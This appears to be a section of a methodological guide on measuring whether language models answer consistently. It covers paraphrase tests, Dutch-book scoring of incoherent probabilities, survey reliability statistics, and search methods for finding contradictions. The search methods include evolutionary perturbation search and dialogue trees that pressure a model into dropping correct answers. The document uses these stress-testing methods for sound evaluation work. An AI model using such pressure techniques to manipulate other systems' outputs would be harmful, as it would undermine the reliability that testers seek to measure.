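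Even a score that ignores correctness can partly reflect ability. If a question has one correct answer, a model that can work it out will give that answer to every wording. A weaker model has to guess, and its guesses may differ from one wording to the next. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues therefore argue in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) that the ability to solve the task is a confounder in tests with answer keys. They designed multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct, and checked whether the model kept its choice after the context grew longer.

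On these questions, size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made their beliefs more consistent but also increased logical failures. A larger model may therefore score higher on an ordinary paraphrase test because it knows more of the answers, not because it holds its beliefs more firmly.

### Consistency as a sign of correctness

Consistent answers are nevertheless more likely to be correct in most tests. Wu and colleagues compared three alternatives with their own measure, C3, which tracks how much a neutral opening sentence changes a model's answers. The table gives each measure's *AUROC*, averaged over 16 models. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

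| Benchmark | C3 | Repeating the prompt | Paraphrasing | Asking for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (facts in long texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
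| MMLU high school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on every benchmark, though often by a small margin. Agreement between paraphrases did slightly worse than agreement between repeats of one prompt, perhaps because the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. All three measures did better than asking the model how confident it was.

On the statistics questions, no method was much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models tended to answer wrongly whether or not the context changed. A measure based on agreement gives such answers a high score. C3 was generally more informative for larger models in the Llama and Mistral families.

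Another check is to cut off a model's written reasoning partway and have the model complete it again. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the original answer recurred more often when it was correct.

In Potash's study, a model's direct answers also tended to be less accurate when they had larger residuals, meaning larger log-odds gaps from the values implied by its other answers. The rank correlation between residual size and error ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

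Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the implied value differ by 0.4, their errors must add up to at least 0.4. This is the equivalent of the c/2 rule for yes/no answers. As with that rule, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both values can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same mean residual (0.26), but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41. Even when Gemini's residual was at most 0.1, its average error was 0.41.

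A large residual doesn't show which value to trust either. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the implied value was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

Well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the predicted outcomes occur, can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the classifier Ibis0 was well calibrated, but its probabilities changed noticeably depending on whether a compelling piece of evidence came first or later in the same list.

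### Errors that consistency doesn't reveal

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) counted how often each of the four combinations occurred. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions. Each of the 23,170 observations compares the answer to an original question with the answers to three variants, such as paraphrases, translations or versions with reordered options. An observation counted as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

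| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. Consistent answers still accounted for 60% of all errors, because they made up nearly 90% of the observations.

If a tester keeps only the consistent answers, the share of errors that remains is

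(share of answers kept) × (error rate among them) / (overall error rate),

which here is 0.897 × 5.8/8.7 = 0.60. The filter cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, and still leaves most of the errors behind. It also discards 1,577 correct answers to remove 801 wrong ones. As a way to rank answers, this consistent/inconsistent split has an AUROC of 0.66, so the result is compatible with the range that Wu and colleagues found.

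Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were the same wrong answer every time. The three multiple-choice datasets contributed 942 consistent errors, and FinQA, which asks for numbers, contributed the other 271. The 77.7% therefore seems to be the multiple-choice share of these errors, with none of the numerical answers counted as identical. It would be clearer to report that 56% of all multiple-choice errors (942 of 1,687) were the same wrong answer in all four versions.

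The researchers also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduced the consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of observations, and took this as evidence that few of these errors were borderline. But four multiple-choice answers that split three to one score 0.59 on their scale, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four to agree. The result is flat above 0.6 largely because they used only four answers.

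Asking a second model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. On the 4,264 observations they shared, both models were wrong 282 times, compared with about 45 expected under independence. Some of these cases could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make both models look wrong when they were right.

### When the link disappears or reverses

In a weak model, consistent answers may be no more likely to be correct than inconsistent ones. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using five styles of prompt. Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, was the most consistent. It gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 questions, but 77 of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy was 39% on these questions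 and 41% on the rest, so keeping only the consistent answers would not have improved accuracy. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was fully consistent on only 35% of the questions, compared with Gemma's 63.5%, but was more accurate overall (49% against 40%).

When we compare models with each other, the more accurate ones can even be less consistent. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models from 2024 and earlier on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original questions and five paraphrases of each. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and +0.79 among larger models.

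The negative correlation probably comes largely from models that always pick the same option. Six of the small models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, such as 22% on one and 27% on another. Six different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, but they would get the same scores if they all always picked the same option. Like the ParaRel baseline, a model that does this is perfectly consistent. As models start to respond to the content of a question, they become less consistent at first. Once they answer most questions correctly, their correct answers agree with each other and consistency rises again.

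These correlations compare whole models, while Wu and Zhang and their colleagues compared answers from the same model. Even if the most consistent model in a group is the least accurate, each model's consistent answers may still be more accurate than its inconsistent ones. A tester who wants to use consistency to find a model's errors needs to check how consistency relates to accuracy within that model.

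### Reporting both scores

A report should include the four counts, laid out like Zhang and colleagues' data above. Readers can use them to calculate accuracy, consistency, the error rate among consistent answers and the share of errors that are consistent. Publishing only accuracy and consistency isn't enough, because a model that scores 80% on both across 100 questions could be wrong on exactly the 20 inconsistent ones, or it could be consistently wrong on 20 and inconsistent on 20 others.

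The tester should calculate accuracy for every wording, not just the original, and calculate consistency without using the answer key. If the report also includes an all-correct score, it should give the share of questions that the model got right on at least one wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reports maths results in this way, using three paraphrases per problem:

| Model and stage | Solved in at least one wording | Solved in all three | Share of solved problems that failed in some wording |
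|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base model | 53% | 26% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on examples | 75% | 58% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, final model | 89% | 84% | 6% |
| DSMath-7B, after fine-tuning on examples | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| DSMath-7B, after reinforcement learning | 45% | 20% | 56% |

Training helped Qwen3-4B solve more problems and solve them more reliably in other wordings. Reinforcement learning changed neither measure for DSMath-7B. The study counted a wording as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The last column also tends to rise with the number of wordings, so a fair comparison needs the same number for each model.

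It also helps to report consistency separately for questions the model can and can't answer. BERT-large's consistency was 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right. The second figure measures how often the model gave the same wrong answer when the wording changed.

If there is no answer key, the tester can have people check a random sample of the consistent answers and another of the inconsistent ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend doing this in each new subject area before relying on a consistency filter. Both samples are needed because checking only the inconsistent answers would have missed 1,213 of the 2,014 errors in their data. The tester should weight the two results by group size when combining them. With 200 checked answers, an error rate of 5.8% has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points.

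## Average inconsistency and the worst that a search can find

If a model contradicts itself on one pair of questions in 1,000, a random sample of 300 pairs will contain no contradiction 74% of the time. A tester who searches for contradictions may still find dozens. Inconsistency can be measured in two ways, and the choice depends on the decision the measurement will inform. *Average inconsistency* is the violation rate on questions drawn at random from a stated population, such as the questions customers sent last month. *Searched inconsistency* is what a tester can find by looking for violations with a given budget.

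| Decision | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model should answer customers' questions? | Average | Customers don't choose questions to cause contradictions |
| Has a new version become less consistent in ordinary use? | Average, on the same sample | Differences on each question cancel out much of the variation |
| Can a model quote odds that other people may bet against? | Searched | Opponents will choose the questions |
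| Can another system rely on the model never breaking a rule? | Searched | A single confirmed violation settles the matter |
| Which faults should developers fix first? | Both | A search supplies examples, and a random sample shows how common they are |

### Rates on a stated population

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports the results of running 270 real user prompts ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 262 of them consistently (97.0%) and Claude 4.7 answered 249 consistently (92.2%), according to the paper's entailment measure. These rates apply to users' real security questions and could be much lower for questions written to confuse a model.

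Even for a clearly defined population of questions, the average inconsistency can depend on how the questions are weighted. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news on questions that the benchmark ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. The sum of its probabilities for an event and the opposite event typically differed from 1 by about 0.22 (the square root of the mean squared gap, 0.047). That mean gave half its weight to the 243 questions from prediction markets and half to the 1,344 from datasets, so each market question counted as much as about 5.5 dataset questions.

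When a random sample contains no violations, the tester can still calculate an upper limit for the violation rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions don't count as 300 independent trials, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others well too.

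### Random search and ranking

The simplest search generates many candidates at random, tests each one and keeps the violations. In 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. The program rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People can't reliably say whether a rating is correct, but they can recognise equivalent positions. For example, if a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.

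Among 200,000 random positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. A sample of 300 positions would usually miss the larger failures. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but this dropped to 0% after Black played the move the program recommended. Letting the program examine eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

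A tester can save calls by ranking the candidates first:

1. Compute a cheap signal for every candidate that might predict a violation.
2. Sort the candidates by this signal.
3. Spend the expensive calls on those at the top.

The same study did this with a BERT model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact in the case rarely changed the prediction, and only when the model's probability was close to 50%. The researchers then paraphrased the fact with the highest weight in the model's final attention layer, where weights indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of the input. Paraphrasing that fact reversed half of the predictions of "no violation" and 7% of the predictions of "violation".

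Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals. A tester who has only text output could start with questions where the model states a probability near 50%, or where a neutral sentence shifts its answer most (measured by C3).

### Evolutionary and guided search

An evolutionary search uses the violations it has already found to create new candidates. The chess study used the following procedure:

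1. Generate 1,000 random boards on which both players have the same four pieces.
2. Score each board by how much its rating changes when the board is rotated by 180 degrees.
3. Select high-scoring boards, pair them, and swap pieces between the two boards in each pair.
4. Make a small random change to each new board, such as moving one piece to a neighbouring square.
5. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then restart with new random boards until the search has covered 50,000 positions.

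The table compares three such searches with a random search of the same size. It gives the percentage of positions in which the rating changed by more than each amount.

| Change in rating | Random | Evolutionary, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
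| More than 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

According to the study, evolutionary search found up to nine times more failures than random search. This matches the first run's result for changes above 0.75, where evolutionary search found roughly 45 positions and random search found five. Random search found more of the small failures, so evolutionary search is mainly useful for finding large ones. Some of the failures it found may be near-copies of each other, because step 4 can rotate or reflect a whole board.

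In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) used four evolutionary algorithms to search for combinations of text changes, such as swapped letters and synonyms, that altered the answers of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B most often while using the fewest tokens. The best of the four algorithms beat random search but took the most computation.

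A search like this can succeed by making the text unreadable. Hyun and colleagues therefore multiply the success rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In their example, a change that succeeds 68% of the time with a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07, while one that succeeds 33% of the time with a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. This penalises garbled text, but similarity scores can remain high even when changing a single word reverses the meaning. Replacing words with contextual synonyms was one of the most effective changes, and a person would need to check that the altered texts kept their original meaning.

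In a model-guided search, a second model reads the earlier answers and writes the next set of related questions, which are meant to draw out conflicting answers. The tester puts these questions to the tested model in fresh calls and returns the answers to the second model for another attempt. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* proposed in 2024 that an adversarial agent could create checks that it predicted a forecaster would fail.

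A search can also happen within one conversation. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes a tree of possible dialogues that start with a model rejecting a false claim. Some branches use the model's small concessions to press for larger ones. Every model tested eventually abandoned its initial position.

### Pricing a violation

A search needs a score that can compare violations of different relations. For probabilities, the score can be the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. A set of bets that wins whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*.

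*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* treats each probability as a price in a market with a fixed payment rule. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to p receives log(p/q) dollars if the statement is true and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false. A negative amount is a loss. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation:

1. The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent.
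2. If the event happens, the trader receives log(p/0.5) + log(p/0.4) = log(p²/0.2).
3. If it doesn't happen, the trader receives log((1 − p)²/0.3).
4. The two amounts are equal when p is about 0.449, which guarantees a profit of about one cent.

For any probabilities a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With 0.89 and 0.01, the sum also differs from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is 5.7 cents. The higher profit makes sense because 0.89 leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen, eleven times the model's direct estimate of 1%.

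The study counts a profit of one cent or more as a violation. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites. The researchers built a forecaster that used arbitrage to correct its own probabilities. It became more consistent on the relations used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved. A good score on a published list of checks may therefore overstate how well a forecaster would do on new ones.

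Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search all possible combinations of bets on a fixed set of events. If p(i) is the model's probability for event i, and b(i) is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), the score is the largest value of

min over outcomes of Σ b(i) × [result(i) − p(i)],

where result(i) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the best stakes exactly.

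For example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's scaled return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. Betting a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the last guarantees a profit of 0.0111. The smallest adjustment that makes the probabilities coherent is also 0.0111 each, raising the first two and lowering the third.

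Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B had a profit of at least 0.01, five times its average, in 6 of the 100 cases. Noise doesn't explain most of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

### Neighbouring facts and misleading context

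A search can also look for surrounding text that makes a model drop a correct answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* introduced a score, *Neighbor-Consistency Belief* (NCB), meant to predict which answers are vulnerable to this. The researchers started with 2,000 questions whose answers don't change over time. A model wrote related questions about each correct answer, covering its attributes, what follows if it is correct, and how it differs from similar answers. After automatic checks, at least two of three experts had to approve each related question. This left an average of 7.84 related questions per fact.

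If f₀ is the share of runs in which a model answers the original question correctly, and f₁ to fₘ are the shares for the m related questions, then

NCB = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m).

A model that always answers the original question and three related ones correctly, but gets a fourth right only 10% of the time, scores 0.1^(1/4) ≈ 0.56. If it never gets the fourth right, it scores 0.

NCB requires an answer key, so it measures accuracy on related questions more than agreement between answers. But some low scores do involve contradictions. In every run, one model said that a railway started in Belfast, which it placed in Waldo County, Maine. When asked separately, it denied that Belfast is in Waldo County.

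In a pilot test, the researchers selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 runs. For each question, they then showed the model responses attributed to other AI systems, all giving the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

The drops were much smaller in the main experiment, which also covered only questions with perfectly consistent correct answers. The table compares results under mild pressure from simulated peers for the 35% of questions with the lowest NCB and the 35% with the highest.

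| Model | Fall in accuracy, low NCB | Fall in accuracy, high NCB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Even when six peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3 30B was right 62% of the time on low-NCB questions and 81% of the time on high-NCB ones. The drop to 33.8% is therefore an extreme result from one set-up, not the typical effect of misleading context. The high-NCB questions were also easier and about better-known facts, which may explain part of the gap.

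### Inconsistency or reasonable updating?

A model that changes its answer after reading new evidence may be updating correctly. Suppose it is 95% sure of its answer, there is only one plausible alternative, and six peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose that alternative. If the peers' errors are independent, the odds in favour of the original answer fall from 19:1 to 19/(7/3)⁶:1, or about 0.12:1, so the model should give that answer a probability of only 11%. But if the six peers are copies of one system that always agree, they provide no more evidence than one peer, and the probability should fall only to 89%.

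The peer test is hard to interpret because the prompt doesn't establish how reliable or independent the peers are. Its request for the model's best answer "based on your training" could also be a reason to ignore the peers.

Some of the other contexts contain no evidence against the correct answer. One model always said that Queen Emma co-founded a hospital in Hawaii, but after reading only that Queen Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom, it named Queen Victoria. Asking models to reconsider also restored some of the correct answers. For Qwen3 30B's low-NCB questions, this reduced the fall in accuracy from 28.8% to 16.0%. This suggests that some of the changes weren't reasoned updates, although models may take a request to reconsider as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

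The tester should give the model the same evidence with every question in a constraint, so that updating on new evidence is not mistaken for inconsistency. Answers that conflict given the same evidence violate the constraint. A change in an answer between contexts is better reported as sensitivity to context.

Andrews and Sarkar tested models by adding a note from the user to each question. One note was "my gut says the probability is around 70%". This supports the event when the question is about the event happening, and supports the negation when the question is about the event not happening. A model that gives the user's guess some weight should raise both probabilities, so the resulting incoherence may be reasonable. The note "My phone battery is at 70%" is irrelevant to both questions, yet it also increased incoherence significantly.

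The models tested in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* changed their positions within a conversation. A model contradicts itself only if it maintains both its first claim and the opposite. If it withdraws the first claim and accepts the opposite, it has revised its position, perhaps for bad reasons.

### Removing false finds

A search that tests many candidates will collect some violations caused by sampling noise. If each of 10,000 candidates has a 1% chance of a random flip that looks like a violation, the search will produce about 100 false finds. If it also finds 20 real contradictions, about 83% of its finds are false. The chess study avoided this problem by making the program almost deterministic, but testers of language models usually can't do that. An evolutionary search can make the problem worse, because a board or question that scores well by luck is more likely to be selected for the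 next generation.

The tester should therefore run every find again and ignore the runs that led to its selection. One extra run may not be enough. The table shows two ways to get 100 false finds from 10,000 candidates, and how many of those finds would conflict again in every fresh run.

| Source of the 100 false finds | After 1 fresh run | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate has a 1% chance of a flip | 1 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
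| 200 candidates have a 50% chance, the rest none | 50 | 25 | 3 |

Requiring a conflict in every fresh run would also discard many real contradictions. One that appears in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten of ten runs. It is better to estimate the conflict rate from the fresh runs and correct it for noise. The reported size of the violation should also be measured on the fresh runs, since the original size is likely to be too high.

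Fresh runs don't filter out apparent violations that come from false constraints, and a search is likely to collect these because they look like the most reliable violations. Someone therefore has to recheck the constraint behind every violation the search finds, as well as any judge's verdict.

### Prevalence and search budgets

The share of candidates that fail in a search does not measure how common failures are. In the chess study, rating changes above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random positions and 0.5% of positions in the second evolutionary run. The program was the same, but the evolutionary search had created positions that were more likely to cause failures.

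A tester can estimate prevalence from a ranked search by also sampling the lower-ranked candidates and weighting the results, as when validating a judge. Suppose a tester ranks 10,000 randomly drawn pairs of questions, finds 50 violations among the top 500, and finds 5 in a random 500 of the rest. The weighted estimate is that 1.45% of all the pairs are violations, compared with 5.5% of the pairs the tester checked. An evolutionary search creates its own candidates, so its results can't be weighted this way, and the tester needs a separate random sample to estimate prevalence.

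Comparing models requires equal search budgets. Suppose model A violates 0.1% of constraints and model B violates 0.05%. A random search has a 63% chance of finding a violation in 1,000 trials of model A, but a 99% chance in 10,000 trials of model B. Model B would then look worse, even though it is more consistent, because the tester ran ten times as many trials on it.

Asking more questions per item gives a test more chances to find an inconsistency, as a larger search budget does. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that up to 47% of its sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. Like other all-or-nothing scores, this share depends on the size of the sets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether probabilities for six nested events are in the right order, so each set has 15 pairs that could fail. In Andrews and Sarkar's measure, adding events can never lower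 the guaranteed profit. When they added 16 questions about joint outcomes for two stocks, the average guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average on the basic test.

For a fair comparison, each model should get the same number of candidates, runs per candidate and restarts, and the same rules for confirming a find. An evolutionary or guided search should adapt to each model separately, because questions developed against one model may not work on another. It should also run several times, since the three chess searches differed by a factor of 2.5 in how many changes above 0.5 they found. The report should give the number of distinct, confirmed contradictions after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates.

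If an evolutionary or guided search finds nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because the candidates weren't a random sample. The tester can instead check how sensitive the search is, for example by instructing a copy of the model to give conflicting answers on ten chosen topics and running the same search on it. An empty result on the original model is more convincing if the search finds eight of the ten planted conflicts than if it finds one.

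## Comparing models with human respondents

People also change their answers to repeated questions, so a model that changes 15% of its answers may be no less consistent than a person. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people to choose between two options, gave them a few similar questions, and then repeated the first one word for word. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people gave a different answer the second time.

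How often people change their answers depends heavily on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place their views on environmental regulation on a seven-point scale. A model that changed 15% of its answers would be steadier than people on the second question and far less steady on the first. A human baseline is therefore useful only if people answered the same questions as the model.

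### Unstable opinions or faulty questions

Survey researchers have argued about these changes for decades. The biographical entry *Philip Converse* recounts that in 1964 Converse, a political scientist, reported that Americans' answers on some issues varied almost as if at random over two and four years. He concluded that many people have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that politicians have long fought over.

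Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that ambiguous questions could produce the instability Converse saw, and that attitudes look stable once a statistical correction removes the error they introduce. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) recounts his argument.

Two interviews aren't enough to distinguish real changes of opinion from random variation, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out. A third interview helps. Suppose answers in consecutive interviews correlate at 0.6. If opinions never change and all the variation in answers is noise, the first and third interviews will also correlate at 0.6. If there is no noise and opinions drift steadily, that correlation will fall to 0.6² = 0.36. According to Zaller and Feldman, panels with three and five interviews suggest that almost all the instability is random.

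Random variation fits both Converse's view and Achen's. Suppose 25% of people change their answer when asked a yes/no question a second time. Half of all respondents may have no opinion and answer at random each time, while the other half never change. Or everyone may have a stable leaning and answer in line with it about 85% of the time. Asking the question ten times would distinguish these cases, since about 50% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case and about 20% in the second. A tester can do this with a model, but a person would notice the repetition.

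Researchers disagree about models much as Converse and Achen disagreed about voters. Hase and colleagues took inconsistent answers as evidence that the models of 2021 had few belief-like qualities, a conclusion similar to Converse's. Smolin and Wilder assume, as Achen did, that a stable belief lies behind each noisy answer. Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether to treat variation between wordings as noise.

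Jenke and King argue that neither Converse's explanation nor Achen's accounts for most of the instability in people's answers. When they improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey, instability did not change significantly. Better wording can shift both of a person's answers by the same amount without changing the difference between them.

They attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, they told participants that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of participants mixed their votes. Some may have been hedging, so this doesn't prove that each vote was random.

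A model sampled at temperature 1 behaves like these voters by design. If a person's answers to a yes-or-no question are also independent draws, each with probability p of being "yes", two of them differ with probability 2p(1 − p), the same as for two runs of a model with the same p.

### Reliability over time and between questions

*Test-retest reliability* is how closely people's results match when they take the same test twice. Researchers measure it by the share of identical answers or by a correlation, and the choice of measure affects the result. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had 1,052 Americans take the same surveys and play the same five economic games twice, two weeks apart. In a later analysis, they compared each person's five choices in the first session with that person's choices in the second, and found an average correlation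 of 0.90. When they instead calculated the correlation across people within each game, the average was only 0.44. The first figure is higher largely because nearly everyone gives more in some games than in others.

*Internal consistency* is the degree to which different questions about the same trait rank people in the same way. The usual measure is *Cronbach's alpha*. For k questions whose answers have equal variances and an average correlation of r with each other, it equals

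kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Ten questions whose answers have an average correlation of 0.3 with each other have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, and twenty such questions have an alpha of 0.90. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if the answers to any two questions are only weakly related. Alpha also depends on how answers vary across people, so it doesn't show whether one person's answers contradict each other.

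### Several sources of error at once

Test-retest reliability covers error from the occasion, and alpha covers error from the choice of questions. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, handles several sources together. It splits the variance of the answers by person, item, wording and occasion, and by combinations of these. If everyone scores lower on a hard item, the ranking of people stays the same, so a comparison of people needs only the parts that involve persons:

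reliability = P / [P + PI/n(i) + PW/n(w) + PO/n(o) + E/(n(i) × n(w) × n(o))].

P is the variance between persons. PI, PW and PO measure how much the differences between persons depend on the item, the wording and the occasion, and E is the remaining variance. n(i), n(w) and n(o) are the numbers of items, wordings and occasions.

Suppose P is 0.40, PI is 0.30, PW is 0.10, PO is 0.05 and E is 0.60. A single answer has a reliability of 0.40/1.45 = 0.28. Asking ten items in two wordings on two occasions raises this to 0.77. Doubling the number of answers raises it to 0.80 if the researcher uses 20 items, or to 0.82 if the researcher uses four wordings. This calculation, called a *decision study*, shows which addition is worth making.

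Messing used the theory to find the sources of error in tests of models. In one test, three judge models rated the safety of 141 answers. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

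For the safety test, Messing calculated that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would lower it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of the design with one prompt and one judge. A tester who compares free-text answers should therefore check several judges before adding many repeats.

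*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applies a similar split to surveys of values. The researchers gave 12 models ten questions from an international survey to see which countries' values the models' answers resembled. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation between runs to the standard deviation between prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. This noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 valid model-question pairs. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map of cultures, comparable to the distance between some countries.

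A ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability between 0.50 and 0.67, depending on how the noise divides between runs and prompts. But the "signal" here is how much these 12 models differ, so adding one model with unusual answers would lower the ratio for all the others without making their answers any steadier.

The study also shows why a comparison with people should keep the survey's own wording. The median ratio for one question was 1.45 when the researchers asked about "the role of God", and fell to 0.95 when they returned to the original wording, which asks how important God is.

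### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise in either of two measurements weakens the correlation between them. If the errors are unrelated, the *correction for attenuation* estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first × reliability of second).

Suppose a tester measures a model's beliefs about many statements in two ways, by asking for probabilities and by offering bets. The results correlate at 0.48. Repeated runs give a reliability of 0.6 for the probabilities and 0.8 for the bets. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to 0.48/√(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69. Noise explains part of the mismatch, but the two methods don't measure exactly the same thing.

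Park and colleagues applied this correction when they compared a model's predictions with people's actual answers. On survey questions with ordered answers, it raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.66. Nearly all of the increase came from correcting for noise in the people's answers, since the model gave almost the same predictions when run twice.

The correction can overshoot. An observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10, but a real correlation can't exceed 1. This can happen by chance, because the tester underestimated a reliability, or because the errors are related, for example when both prompts contain the same misleading phrase.

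### Scores relative to human consistency

A *human-normalised score* is the rate at which a model agrees with people, divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If a model matches people's answers 80% of the time, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time, the score is 80/85 = 0.94.

Park and colleagues used such a score to judge simulated respondents. They gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, as that person would. The model matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, while the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the score was 0.85. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites this figure.

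The score of 0.85 is less impressive when compared with simpler baselines. A model that knew only each person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers and score 0.33. Subtracting 27 percentage points from both the model's agreement and the participants' to correct for chance lowers the 0.85 to 0.77 and the 0.71 to about 0.57.

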